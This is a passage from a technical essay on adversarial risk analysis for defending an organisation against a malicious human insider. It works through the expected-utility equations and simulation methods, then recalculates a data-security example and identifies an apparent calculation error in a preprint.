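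EU(d1) = Σ꜀ p_D(c|d1) × Σ_b p_D(b|d1, c) × EU(d1, b)

The inner sum averages over whether the culture blocks the attack, and the outer sum over which culture the defence produces.

For example, suppose that a good culture blocks 70% of attacks and a poor one 20%. Staff training gives an 80% chance of a good culture, and close monitoring gives 40%. The chance of blocking an attack is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 with training and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 with monitoring. Monitoring works better once an attack has started, so an unblocked attack causes an average loss of 40 units, compared with 50 under training. Training is still the better choice, because the average loss per attack is 0.4 × 50 = 20 with training and 0.6 × 40 = 24 with monitoring. A defender who assumed the same chance of a block for both would choose monitoring.

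In the earlier draft, Joshi and colleagues instead divided other employees into good employees, employees who weaken security without meaning to harm the organisation, and malicious insiders. They worked out separate games in which these groups act one after another or at the same time. They later gave up this approach because the mix of employees differs between organisations and the same people also serve as defenders, some more effectively than others. A single culture variable is much easier to use, but it does little to distinguish a company with one resentful department from a company with mild discontent everywhere.

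Culture also affects the result only by blocking attacks. The insider chooses what to attack after the point where he could be blocked, so "blocked" is best read as "no attack gets under way", whether because a colleague reported him or because nobody wanted to attack. The equations contain no separate effect of culture on identification, although colleagues who don't report suspicious behaviour probably don't help investigators much either. The defender can allow for this in p_D(e|d1, a, s) if she treats an attack that got through as evidence of a poor culture. In the example, if she chooses training, the chance of a poor culture rises from 20% to 40% once an attack has got through.

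### One insider and one round

Both models stop after the follow-up response, so when the defender chooses d2, she must include everything she expects to happen later in a single utility number. That number does not show the assumptions behind it. In the product-design example, the major upgrade was worth 20 against an unidentified insider because she expected him to stay for five years. If he were going to leave after two, it would be worth 2 × 10 − 30 = −10 and the minor upgrade 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, so she would do best to buy neither.

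A single number also can't reflect what the defender learns over time. A second theft after a major upgrade would suggest that the insider has more access than she thought, while two years without a theft might mean that he has left. The insider also learns, because he can see which gaps she closed.

The models also have only one attacker. Joshi and colleagues argue that the defender can model insiders separately if they act independently. But one upgrade protects her against all of them, so she can't choose her response to each separately. If she hasn't identified anyone, she may not know whether two thefts were the work of one person or two.

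In 2009, Rios and colleagues listed longer interactions, several attackers and an unknown number of attackers as open questions. Ten years later, Joshi and colleagues suggested treating a long conflict as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which each choice brings a reward and changes the situation for the next one. They wrote that nobody had yet developed a general ARA solution of this kind.

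Some of these gaps have since narrowed. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) extended the expected-utility formula to several opponents who act at the same time, using a joint forecast of their actions. The number of combinations to forecast grows quickly with the number of opponents. If five insiders can each make a small, medium or large attack, or none, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The defender needs only five separate forecasts if the insiders act independently, but independence is doubtful when the same round of redundancies has angered all five.

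Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, developed an ARA version of the Markov decision process. Their defender learns from experience how much each situation is worth to her. If x is the current situation, including any defences already in place, its value V(x) satisfies:

V(x) = max over d of Σₐ p_D(a|x) × [r(x, d, a) + γ × Σₓ′ p(x′|x, d, a) × V(x′)]

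Here r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. She uses her forecast of the opponent to pick the action with the highest expected total of immediate reward and discounted later value. This would replace the single number for later consequences with an explicit calculation.

Gallego and colleagues tested the approach in simulated games. In one, a learner repeatedly chose between two boxes, one worth 50 and the other −50, while an opponent who had studied the learner's habits decided which box held which reward. Over 5,000 rounds, a learner that ignored the opponent ended with rewards of about −20, while one that modelled the opponent as a strategic player reached about 40. In another game, a defender with two units of resources protected three positions against two attackers, and again did better by forecasting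 the attackers' actions.

An organisation facing a hidden insider would struggle to use this method as it stands. Gallego and colleagues assume that each side eventually sees what the other did and gained. They argue this is reasonable in security because logs and forensic work usually reveal an attacker's actions afterwards. But those records may show that someone copied a file without showing who did it, and a defender who can't link two thefts to the same person has little basis for learning how that person behaves. She will also see only a handful of incidents, whereas the simulated learner saw thousands. Gallego and colleagues say a defender could replace the forecast with one based on partial or delayed observations, but they leave fully developing this to future work.

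Caballero, Banks and Wu (2022), in *Defense and security planning under resource uncertainty and multi-period commitments*, adapted ARA for public bodies that must plan over several periods without knowing their future resources. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) models a convoy that chooses its route step by step while an opponent tries to make the journey worse. The convoy starts with probabilities for the type of opponent it faces and revises them along the way. In this simple version, the opponent knows all the payoffs and costs, which may be too much to assume even of an insider.

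Researchers using equilibrium methods have gone further in modelling continuing attacks that involve an insider. In *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats*, Chen, Chen and Hong (2022) modelled a defender, a persistent outside attacker and an insider. They found that the defender should act more often against an inadvertent insider than against a malicious one, although the malicious one leaves her worse off. In *BG-FlipIn*, Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025) made the defender unsure which kind of insider she faces and added a corrupt insider whom the outside attacker pays. The defender and the outside attacker keep retaking control of a shared resource, and neither can see who holds it without making a move. But the probabilities of the three kinds of insider are public, so the model relies on the common prior that ARA was meant to avoid.

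None of these extensions of ARA deals with an insider who stays unidentified from one round to the next. For now, a defender can rerun the one-round model after each incident with a revised forecast. This accounts for what she has learned so far, but not for the value of what each defence would help her find out.

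## Forecasting the insider by modelling his decision

The calculations so far took the attack forecast, p_D(a|d1), as given. Banks and colleagues consider it the hardest input to obtain in practice. A defender can use conventional risk analysis to estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, and she can examine her own preferences. But to forecast the attack, she has to judge what the insider will decide. She can state the probabilities directly or derive them from a model of his decision.

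### Two ways to get the forecast

Eliciting probabilities directly from an expert is quick, and the data example takes only six. The expert can also use knowledge that is hard to model, such as her memory of how a similar case unfolded. But if she answers "15%", she has weighed the insider's motives, opportunities and fear of getting caught without writing any of it down, so a colleague who would answer "5%" can't tell where they disagree.

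In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues compare modelling a forecast with the way successful forecasters split a hard estimate into several easier ones. The parts may be easier to judge, but there are many more of them. For the data example, Joshi and colleagues replace the six probabilities with 99 distributions: 36 for the insider's utilities, 36 for how he expects the defender to respond, 18 for his chance of being identified and 9 for his chance of success.

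### Simulating his choice

The defender assumes that the insider picks the attack with the highest expected utility, judged by his own preferences and beliefs. She doesn't know these, so she describes them with random utilities, U_A, and random probabilities, P_A. His expected utility for an attack is then uncertain too:

Ψ_A(d1, a) = Σₛ P_A(s|d1, a) × Σₑ P_A(e|d1, a, s) × Σ_d2 P_A(d2|d1, a, s, e) × U_A(a, s, e, d2)

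This resembles the defender's own calculation, except that he averages over her follow-up response, because he can only guess at it. His best attack, and the forecast that follows from it, are:

A*(d1) = the a that maximises Ψ_A(d1, a)

p_D(a|d1) = Pr(A*(d1) = a)

The defender can rarely work out that last probability on paper, so she simulates it:

1. Draw one complete set of utilities and beliefs from the distributions. This describes one insider she might be facing.
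2. Calculate his expected utility for each attack under the initial defence d1, including the option of not attacking if the model has one.
3. Record which option is best for him.
4. Repeat N times, and divide the number of times each attack came out best by N.
5. Do the same for every other initial defence.

In each draw, the simulated insider takes his best option without randomizing. The forecast falls between 0 and 1 only because the defender doesn't know which of the simulated insiders matches the one she employs. Each draw corresponds to what Harsanyi called a type, but without his assumption of a common prior.

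### An insider with a threshold

Suppose the insider can either attack or not, and an attack either succeeds or fails. Ríos Insua and colleagues set his utility at 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. His utility for not attacking lies somewhere in between. His expected utility from attacking then equals his perceived chance of success, so he attacks if that chance exceeds his utility for not attacking. If he would gain G from a success, lose L from a failure and get zero from not attacking, this threshold is L/(G + L). For example, an insider who would gain 4 from a success and lose 6 from a failure attacks if he thinks his chance of success is above 60%.

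The defender thinks the insider's threshold for attacking could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and his perceived chance of success anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, with all values in each range equally likely. His perceived chance can exceed his threshold only if both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. Each has a ½ chance of lying there, and when both do, the perceived chance is larger half the time. She therefore forecasts a ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% chance of attack. If she used only the midpoints, she would compare a perceived chance of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.6 and conclude that he never attacks.

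Now suppose a new defence lowers his perceived chance to between 0.1 and 0.5. The two ranges then overlap only from 0.4 to 0.5, a quarter of each, so the forecast falls to ¼ × ¼ × ½, or about 3%. Lowering his perceived chance by 10 percentage points cuts the forecast by three-quarters because only the most confident of the possible insiders would have attacked without the new defence.

Replacing the midpoints with ranges can also change the best defence. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a company choosing among ten levels of protection against a hacker. If the company uses single best guesses for the hacker's preferences and beliefs, it predicts that he will attack at levels 0 to 7 but not at 8 or 9, so it should buy level 8. If it uses distributions around those guesses instead, level 9 becomes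 the better choice.

The 12.5% also assumes that the threshold and the perceived chance are independent. If ranking insiders by confidence exactly reversed their ranking by threshold, so that the most confident had the lowest thresholds, the forecast would double to 25%. If the two rankings matched exactly, each insider's perceived chance would be 0.2 below his threshold and nobody would attack.

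Simulation adds its own error. With the 1,000 draws that Joshi and colleagues use, an estimate of 12.5% has a standard error of about one percentage point. A million draws would reduce the standard error to about 0.03 percentage points.

This sampling error undermines Ríos Insua and colleagues' argument that modelling tends to give more precise estimates than direct elicitation. They compare the variance of the two kinds of forecast when the expert knows very little. For direct elicitation, they let the probability of attack take any value from 0 to 1, provided that defending the target does not make an attack more likely, and get a variance of 0.056. For the modelled forecast, they make similarly vague assumptions about the threshold and the perceived chances, run 10,000 simulations of 10,000 draws each, and get a variance of about 0.000022.

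But the smaller figure measures only sampling error. Under their assumptions, the exact forecast for an undefended target is 2/3, and an estimate of 2/3 from 10,000 draws has a variance of (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000 = 0.000022. Repeating the simulation with the same inputs therefore gives nearly the same answer. Two experts might still choose very different inputs, and experiments are needed to test whether the resulting forecasts are accurate.

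### How experts supply the inputs

The defender can't interview the insider about his aims, so she or other experts have to estimate them. For his beliefs, Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest starting from the defender's own probability if she thinks he has similar information. If she puts the chance that a theft succeeds at 0.4, she centres her forecast of his estimate on 0.4 and then judges how far his might differ from hers. But an insider may know things she doesn't, such as that nobody reads the access logs, so her own probability is a doubtful starting point.

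She can express that judgement as a range, as in the threshold example, or as a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. She can calculate them from a mean m and a variance v:

α = m × k and β = (1 − m) × k, where k = m(1 − m)/v − 1

A mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a variance of 0.01, so k = 23, α = 9.2 and β = 13.8. The formula takes the variance, but it is easy to enter the standard deviation by mistake, as Ríos Insua and colleagues do in an example about a computer user who may lose part of her assets to an attack. They want a mean loss of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15, but they enter 0.15 as the variance. The curve then has most of its weight near 0 and 1 instead of near 0.6. Correcting the mistake would not change the best defence in their example.

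For more than two possibilities, such as three follow-up responses, the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to several probabilities that add up to one. With parameters of 1, 3 and 6, the probabilities the insider assigns average 10% for a major upgrade, 30% for a minor one and 60% for none. Parameters of 10, 30 and 60 give the same averages, but describe a defender who is much surer of what the insider expects.

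The defender can model the insider's utilities by listing what he may care about, perhaps money, revenge and staying hidden, and giving each aim an uncertain weight. She then adds a distribution for his attitude to risk, since a man with gambling debts may prefer a small chance of a large sum to a smaller sum he is sure to get.

Experts may find weights hard to state, so Wang and Bier (2013), whose method Ríos Insua and colleagues describe, ask them only to rank the attacker's options from his point of view. An algorithm then looks for a distribution of weights that would reproduce the rankings, including the experts' disagreements. The model also includes an unobserved aim to account for whatever the experts have left out, which is useful for insiders because their motives may include a grievance that no one at work knows about.

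If several experts each produce a forecast, the defender can combine them with Cooke's classical method, which gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. She may struggle to find suitable questions about insiders, because organisations keep many cases to themselves.

### What he expects her to do

Joshi and colleagues single out the insider's forecast of the defender's follow-up response as an input that these procedures may not cover. Suppose that a failed theft would reduce the insider's utility by 6 units. A successful one would increase it by 9 if the firm changes nothing afterwards, because he can steal again, but by only 1.5 if a major upgrade follows. His threshold is then 6/(9 + 6) = 0.4 if he is sure there will be no upgrade, and 6/(1.5 + 6) = 0.8 if he is sure of a major one. Uncertainty about what he expects the defender to do could therefore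 account for the whole range of thresholds in the earlier example.

To derive the insider's expectations, the defender has to model his model of her, which includes his view of her model of him, and so on. This regress arises even in the one-round model, where she moves last and he can predict her response if he can guess her utilities. Her utility for an upgrade includes what she expects him to do later if he keeps his job, so to guess it he has to model her forecast of him. If he can't see her initial defence, he has to forecast that too.

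Level-k thinking stops the regress after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't consider the opponent's reasoning. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In the earlier audit game, the insider cannot see whether the defender audits. He steals if he thinks the chance of an audit is below 1/3, and the defender audits if she thinks the chance of theft is above 1/10. The table shows the resulting choices at successive levels, starting from two guesses about what a level-0 defender does.

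| Level | Player | If a level-0 defender audits 50% of the time | If a level-0 defender audits 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insider | Stays honest | Steals |
| 2 | Defender | Does not audit | Audits |
| 3 | Insider | Steals | Stays honest |
| 4 | Defender | Audits | Does not audit |

An insider who thinks one step ahead does the opposite of one who thinks three steps ahead, and both switch if the starting guess changes. So the defender needs evidence about where his reasoning starts as well as how far it goes. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. This supports keeping the chain short, but it doesn't help her choose the starting point. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* combines level-k thinking with robust optimisation, which looks for a decision that holds up across a range of inputs.

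The defender can instead keep adding steps until she has no more information to use, then use a vague distribution, meant to favour no value over another. Banks and colleagues find this more natural than fixing the number of steps. In the audit game, she could treat every value of the probability the insider assigns to an audit as equally likely. He steals if that probability is below 1/3, so she puts the chance of theft at 33%.

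No evidence supports that figure, and it depends on how she lists the options. Suppose she distinguishes surprise audits from scheduled ones, although both catch him equally well. If she treats all combinations of the three probabilities (surprise audit, scheduled audit, no audit) as equally likely, the forecast falls to 11%. With three kinds of audit it falls to 4%, and she stops auditing. She could also express her ignorance by assuming that he sees a 50% chance of an audit, in which case he stays honest and the forecast is zero.

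Camacho and colleagues start with vague distributions for the attacker's beliefs about the defender's moves. Once they have worked out her best response at a late stage, they centre his beliefs on that response and leave some uncertainty around it. For an insider, this assumes that he can roughly predict her response, which is plausible if he has watched the firm deal with earlier thefts, but less so if he is a contractor in his first month.

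### Insiders who reason differently

Not every insider compares expected utilities. Banks and colleagues describe several other kinds of opponent, each of which requires different information from the defender.

| Kind of insider | How he chooses | How the defender forecasts him |
|---|---|---|
| Non-strategic | By habit, impulse or a fixed rule | From past behaviour or expert opinion |
| Level-k | Best reply to a defender one level below him | From his utilities and beliefs, and his view of her at each lower level |
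| Equilibrium-seeking | His part of an equilibrium | By solving the game as she thinks he sees it |
| Mirror-image | By analysing her as she analyses him | By finding forecasts for the two sides that are consistent with each other |

Modelling a non-strategic insider takes the least theory but the most data. The defender can start with a notional count for each action, add the number of times she has seen it, and divide by the total for all actions. Suppose she starts with a count of 1 each for no theft, a small theft and a large theft, and her records show four years without a theft and one year with a small one. Her forecast for a large theft next year is 1/8, or 12.5%, although there has never been one. With so few records, the starting counts strongly affect the forecast. She also needs a separate record for each defence if she wants the forecast to depend on which one she chooses.

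For an equilibrium-seeking insider, the defender works out the equilibrium she thinks he would find and uses his strategy in it as her forecast. Mirror-image reasoning is similar, and Banks and colleagues find that in a two-person auction it gives the same answer as a Bayesian game. With three bidders the answers can differ, because one bidder may expect a second to bid high while thinking the third expects the second to bid low. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* suggests the mirror-image approach for cases where the opponent must also learn as he goes.

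The defender doesn't have to settle on one kind of insider. She can make a forecast for each kind, m, and weight it by the probability that he is of that kind:

p_D(a|d1) = Σₘ p_D(m) × p_D(a|d1, m)

The mixture can include people who would never consider an attack. If the defender thinks 2% of staff in a certain post bear a grudge, and the 12.5% forecast applies only to them, her forecast for an unknown employee in that post is 0.25%.

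*Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) shows how the defender can revise the weights she gives to different models of her opponent as she observes his actions. Suppose that in the audit game she gives equal weight to three possibilities: the insider acts from habit and steals 30% of the time, he seeks an equilibrium and steals 10% of the time, or he is a level-1 thinker who expects audits half the time and so stays honest. Her forecast of theft is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 13.3%, so she audits.

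If he steals, she can rule out the level-1 thinker, the weight on habit rises to 75%, and her next forecast is 25%. If he stays honest, the weights barely move and the forecast falls to 11.5%. After a second honest round it is 9.9%, just low enough for her to stop auditing. This calculation assumes that she always finds out whether he stole, and that he doesn't change his behaviour in response to hers.

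Planning only for the most likely kind of insider can be a mistake. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) points out that, for automated players, the reply to the most likely level need not have the highest expected return. The same is true of audits. Suppose the defender is 80% sure that the insider is at level 1 and will stay honest, but gives a 20% chance to level 3, at which he steals. The reply to level 1 is not to audit, but then she loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, while an audit costs 1.

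### When there are too many options to try

The simulation described above tries every attack against every defence, which is easy with three of each. With 1,000 possible defences, 1,000 attacks, 1,000 simulated insiders and 100 simulated outcomes for each combination, it takes 100 billion draws.

Augmented probability simulation avoids trying everything. Bielza and colleagues introduced it in 1999 for ordinary decision problems, and Ekin and colleagues adapted it to ARA. The method treats the defender's own decision as if it were random too, and samples it together with the attack and the outcome from a specially constructed distribution:

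π(d, a, s) ∝ u_D(d, s) × p_D(s|d, a) × p_D(a|d)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Summing over all attacks and outcomes gives each defence a probability proportional to its expected utility, so the defence that appears most often in the samples is the best one. The utilities must be positive, which the defender can ensure by adding a constant to all of them.

To draw the samples, the computer takes a random walk through the defences. At each step it proposes another defence, draws an attack from the forecast for that defence, and then draws an outcome. If the new result has at least as much utility as the current one, it moves to the new defence. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new utility divided by the old. The walk therefore spends more time among better defences. A similar walk through the insider's options finds his best attack for each set of utilities and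 beliefs that the defender draws.

If two defences have expected utilities of 3 and 1, the walk spends 75% of its time at the better one. If they have 10 and 9.9, it divides its time almost equally, and the better one is hard to identify. Ekin and colleagues therefore draw many outcomes at each step instead of one, which raises the expected utilities to a high power. With a power of 100, the walk would spend about 73% of its time at the better defence.

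Ekin and colleagues compared the two methods on a simple game in which each side chose what share of its resources to commit, from 0 to 1. Ordinary simulation was faster at finding the answer to within 0.1 (0.007 seconds against 0.24), but the new method was faster at finding it to within 0.01 (2.5 seconds against 13.5). So an employer with a handful of possible defences doesn't need the new method, but it may help one dividing a budget among many controls.

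Camacho and colleagues extended the method to games in which each side makes any number of decisions, in any order that an influence diagram can represent. In 1986, Ross Shachter posed the problem of how to solve influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker, and they describe their work as the first general solution. Their algorithm works backwards, alternating between the defender's decisions and forecasts of the attacker's.

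Camacho and colleagues tried the method on an invented case in which one country may use disinformation during a pandemic to make people in another behave in ways that spread infection. The defending country first decides how much to spend on prevention, while the attacker decides how much to invest in the campaign. The attacker then learns what the defender spent and chooses how intense the campaign will be, and the defender responds. All four choices can take any value from 0 to 1, so Camacho and colleagues solved the later stages only at selected points and trained neural networks to fill in the rest. To forecast the intensity, for instance, they simulated 100 attackers at each of 1,681 combinations of the two initial investments.

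The defender's best plan was to commit 70% of her prevention budget at the start. The forecast was that the attacker would most likely invest nothing but occasionally invest everything he had. An average would have hidden this split, which matters for her second decision. She should spend almost nothing on a response if there is no attack and almost everything if there is a full one.

An employer could use the same algorithm for an insider who first decides whether to acquire extra access and later decides how much to copy. She would need distributions for his preferences and beliefs at both stages. The first-stage distributions would have to cover people who ask for extra access only because their work requires it.

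## A data security case calculated from start to finish

Joshi and colleagues assigned numbers to the data example and solved it twice, first with a directly elicited attack forecast and then with a modelled one. Staff training was the best option in the first calculation and anomaly detection in the second. They made up all the inputs, so the case is not evidence about real insiders, but it is small enough to check by hand. Checking it shows that the modelled insider would rather fail than succeed, and that an error in the preprint changes the preprint's final advice.

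The organisation in the example collects information. Only authorised staff can enter its sites and use its computer systems, and it is considering adding another layer of security. The insider may want money, data or secrets, or he may want to blow the whistle. Joshi and colleagues set these differences aside and let him choose only the size of his attack, without the option of staying honest.

### The defender's numbers

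The defender's utility is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Utility |
|---|---|
| Initial defence | Anomaly detection −100, training −60, random audits −50 |
| Outcome and detection | Attack fails: 100 if she identifies the insider, 0 if not. Attack succeeds: 50 if she identifies him, −100 if not |
| Follow-up response | Minor upgrade 25, major upgrade 0, no upgrade −100 |

The defender cares a great deal about identifying the insider. She values a successful theft at 50 if she catches the thief, and a failed attempt at 0 if she can't identify who made it. This ranking could make sense if an unidentified thief is sure to come back, but it is harder to justify if the thief she catches has already taken the organisation's most valuable data.

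The follow-up response has a separate utility, so the best one is always a minor upgrade. The advice about what to do after an attack therefore depends only on one line of the inputs.

She also needs the chance that each attack succeeds and the chance that she identifies the insider afterwards. Each cell below gives the figures for a small, a medium and a large attack, in that order.

| Initial defence | Attack succeeds | She identifies him after a success | She identifies him after a failure |
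|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 10%, 7%, 5% | 60%, 70%, 80% | 70%, 80%, 90% |
| Training | 30%, 25%, 20% | 30%, 40%, 50% | 40%, 50%, 60% |
| Random audits | 50%, 40%, 30% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% |

Anomaly detection is the strongest defence on every measure, but it costs 40 units more than training and 50 more than audits, so the defender has to decide whether it is worth the extra money.

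### One attack worked out in full

Take a large attack against anomaly detection. If it succeeds, she identifies the insider 80% of the time, which is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 on average. If it fails, she identifies him 90% of the time, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The attack succeeds 5% of the time, so the average over both outcomes is:

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 90 = 86.5

She then subtracts 100 for the anomaly detection and adds 25 for the minor upgrade, which leaves 11.5. The same steps give the other eight values:

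| Initial defence | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −13 | −0.25 | 11.5 |
| Training | −23.5 | −7.5 | 8 |
| Random audits | −62.5 | −53 | −43.5 |

The defender does better the larger the attack, whichever defence she has. Large attacks fail more often, and under anomaly detection and training they also expose the insider more often. When a large attack does succeed, it is no worse for the defender than a small one, because her utility for a successful theft does not depend on its size.

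Random audits cannot be the right choice under any attack forecast, because their best value, −43.5, is below the worst value for either of the other defences. The forecast matters only for choosing between anomaly detection and training.

### Two forecasts and two answers

The two forecasts give these probabilities for a small, a medium and a large attack:

| Initial defence | Direct elicitation | Expected utility | Modelled forecast | Expected utility |
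|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 80%, 15%, 5% | −9.9 | 6.7%, 9.0%, 84.3% | 8.8 |
| Training | 20%, 60%, 20% | −7.6 | 49.9%, 18.9%, 31.2% | −10.65 |
| Random audits | 50%, 40%, 10% | −56.8 | 19.6%, 10.5%, 69.9% | −48.2 |

For example, the expected utility of anomaly detection under the modelled forecast is 0.067 × (−13) + 0.090 × (−0.25) + 0.843 × 11.5 = 8.8.

Most of the reversal comes from the anomaly detection row. In the directly elicited forecast, the insider keeps his attacks small when someone is watching the network. In the modelled forecast, he makes a large attack 84% of the time. A large attack against anomaly detection ends with a failed theft and an identified thief, the result she values most, 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time. The expected utility of anomaly detection therefore rises by nearly 19 units, while that of training falls by 3.

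Before costs, anomaly detection is worth 37.7 units more than training under the direct forecast and 59.4 units more under the modelled one. It costs 40 units more, so training is better by 2.3 units under the direct forecast, while anomaly detection is better by 19.4 units under the modelled one.

Anomaly detection also has the higher expected utility for each size of attack, so it would always rank first if the insider made the same mix of attacks under both defences. Training ranks first under the direct forecast only because the expert thinks anomaly detection would push the insider towards small attacks, which lower a defence's expected utility in this example. Most security managers would instead count it as a success if monitoring led an insider to steal fewer files.

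The case shows that the way a defender obtains her forecast can change what she buys. It can't show whether the direct or the modelled forecast was more accurate, because there is no real insider to compare them with, although Joshi and colleagues' description of the direct forecast as the defender's "first uninstructed intuition" might suggest that the modelled one corrects it. To judge whether the change is an improvement, one has to look at how the insider arrives at his choice.

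### Why the modelled insider wants a large attack

A large attack is the insider's best option against anomaly detection in 84% of the simulations, despite its poor odds. On average, the simulated insiders put its chance of success at 5% and their chance of being identified if it fails at 90%.

The explanation lies in what he expects the defender to do next. She has assigned him utilities between −100 and 100 for every combination of attack, outcome, detection and follow-up response. If a large attack fails and she identifies him, his utility averages −95 when a major upgrade follows, −65 when a minor one follows and 99 when nothing changes. After such a failure he expects these responses with average probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%, so the failure is worth:

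0.01 × (−95) + 0.09 × (−65) + 0.90 × 99 = 82.3

If the attack succeeds and she identifies him, the three utilities are −85, −20 and 99. But now he expects a major upgrade half the time, a minor one 49% of the time and no upgrade only 1% of the time:

0.50 × (−85) + 0.49 × (−20) + 0.01 × 99 = −51.3

The next table adds the two cases in which she does not identify him, and sets his values beside hers for the same results.

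| Result of a large attack | Chance of no upgrade, as he sees it | His average utility | Her utility for the outcome and detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, identified | 90% | 82 | 100 |
| Fails, unidentified | 80% | 67 | 0 |
| Succeeds, identified | 1% | −51 | 50 |
| Succeeds, unidentified | 1% | −56 | −100 |

The insider and the defender have the same favourite result, in which the insider fails and gets caught, and the same worst result, in which he gets away with a large theft. He also prefers failure to success for small and medium attacks under all three defences.

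This conflicts with Joshi and colleagues' statement that the attacker is better off if he succeeds and the defender does not detect him. Their utilities mostly fit that statement as long as her follow-up response stays the same. For example, if she identifies him and makes a minor upgrade, he prefers a large attack to succeed rather than fail by 45 units. But if she makes no upgrade, a large attack is worth no more to him when it succeeds than when it fails. For a large attack, the difference between a major upgrade and none is worth 180 to 195 units to him, far more than the theft itself. Since he believes that success provokes an upgrade and failure usually doesn't, he prefers to fail.

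A smaller conflict concerns detection. After a successful large attack and a minor upgrade, he averages −20 if she has identified him and −30 if she hasn't, whereas with small and medium attacks he does worse if identified. This may be an error in the inputs. It has little effect under anomaly detection, where he hardly ever expects a large attack to succeed.

His average expected utility for each attack helps explain the pattern of the forecast. In these figures, the parameter of each exponential distribution in the preprint is treated as its mean. Treating it as the rate, the other common convention, would change each figure by at most 3 units.

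| Initial defence | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 56 | 53 | 74 |
| Training | −9 | −20 | −15 |
| Random audits | 13 | 4 | 31 |

In each row, the attack with the highest average is also the one he chooses most often in the simulation. Under anomaly detection and random audits he picks the large attack, which is the most likely to fail. Under training he thinks an attack of any size will probably succeed, with average probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% for the three sizes. He leans towards a small attack because he thinks a small success is the least likely to make the defender upgrade.

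Those beliefs about training are far from the defender's own, which are 30%, 25% and 20%. By contrast, she centres his beliefs about the chance that she will identify him on her own. She may have a reason to think that insiders underrate staff training, but Joshi and colleagues do not give one.

It is hard to think of a real insider who fits these utilities. Unchanged defences mainly help a thief who still has his job and can try again, but the organisation will normally remove his access once it has identified him. A spy who wanted to test the alarms might be content with a failed attempt, but he would surely choose a small one and hope that nobody traced it to him.

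The insider also wrongly thinks the defender will probably do nothing after a failed attack, when she has already worked out that a minor upgrade is best in every case. If he foresaw that, a large success would be worth −20 or −30 to him and a large failure −65 or −60, so he would prefer to succeed. The rule that Camacho and colleagues use, which centres the attacker's beliefs on the defender's calculated response, would have removed this mismatch. An insider can misjudge his employer, but here the misjudgement produces most of the forecast, so the defender would want some evidence for it before spending an extra 40 units.

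For anomaly detection, the direct forecast is arguably more believable than the modelled one, because it fits the familiar expectation that a closely watched employee takes less. But the defender can trace the modelled forecast's 84% back to the particular utilities and beliefs that produced it and see that something has gone wrong.

### Adding the workplace culture

In their second model, where workplace culture may block an attack, Joshi and colleagues assume that most employees want their employer to trust them and would resent surveillance or random checks. They also assume that training and audits block attacks reliably only in a good culture.

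| Initial defence | Chance of a good culture | Attack blocked in a good culture | Attack blocked in a poor culture | Attack blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Training | 70% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Random audits | 30% | 70% | 20% | 35% |

The last column averages over the two cultures. Anomaly detection harms the culture more than training does, but it still blocks more attacks because it depends less on colleagues' cooperation.

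If the culture blocks the attack, the defender's utility is 100 minus the cost of the initial defence (0 for anomaly detection, 40 for training and 50 for audits). If the attack gets through, her expected utility is the figure from the first model minus 50.

With the direct forecast, an unblocked attack leaves her with an expected −7.6 − 50 = −57.6 under training. The expected utility of training is then:

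0.59 × 40 + 0.41 × (−57.6) = −0.02

Anomaly detection comes to −12.0 and random audits to −51.9, so training is again the best choice, by a wider margin than before. Anomaly detection's strength against the attacks that get through matters less when the culture stops most attacks under either defence.

### An error in the preprint

The calculation with the modelled forecast should follow the same steps. Subtracting 50 from 8.8, −10.65 and −48.2 gives the expected utilities when the attack gets through. Joshi and colleagues' preprint has quite different numbers:

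| Initial defence | Lowest and highest possible values | Preprint | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −63 to −38.5 | −36.04 | −41.2 |
| Training | −73.5 to −42 | −22.54 | −60.6 |
| Random audits | −112.5 to −93.5 | −192.46 | −98.2 |

The preprint's three values can't be right, whatever the insider does. Each should be an average of the defender's results for small, medium and large attacks, so it must lie between the worst and best of those results, but all three values fall outside that range.

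The most likely cause is a mix-up of rows and columns. Using the modelled forecast's first column (the chances of a small attack under the three defences) as the row for anomaly detection, and the other columns as the rows for the other two defences, gives −36.8, −21.9 and −192.3. Each is within one unit of the preprint's figure, and a new run of 1,000 simulated insiders could easily account for the difference. With this mix-up, the "probabilities" for the three defences would add up to 0.76, 0.38 and 1.85 instead of 1, which would explain why training looks far too good and random audits far too bad.

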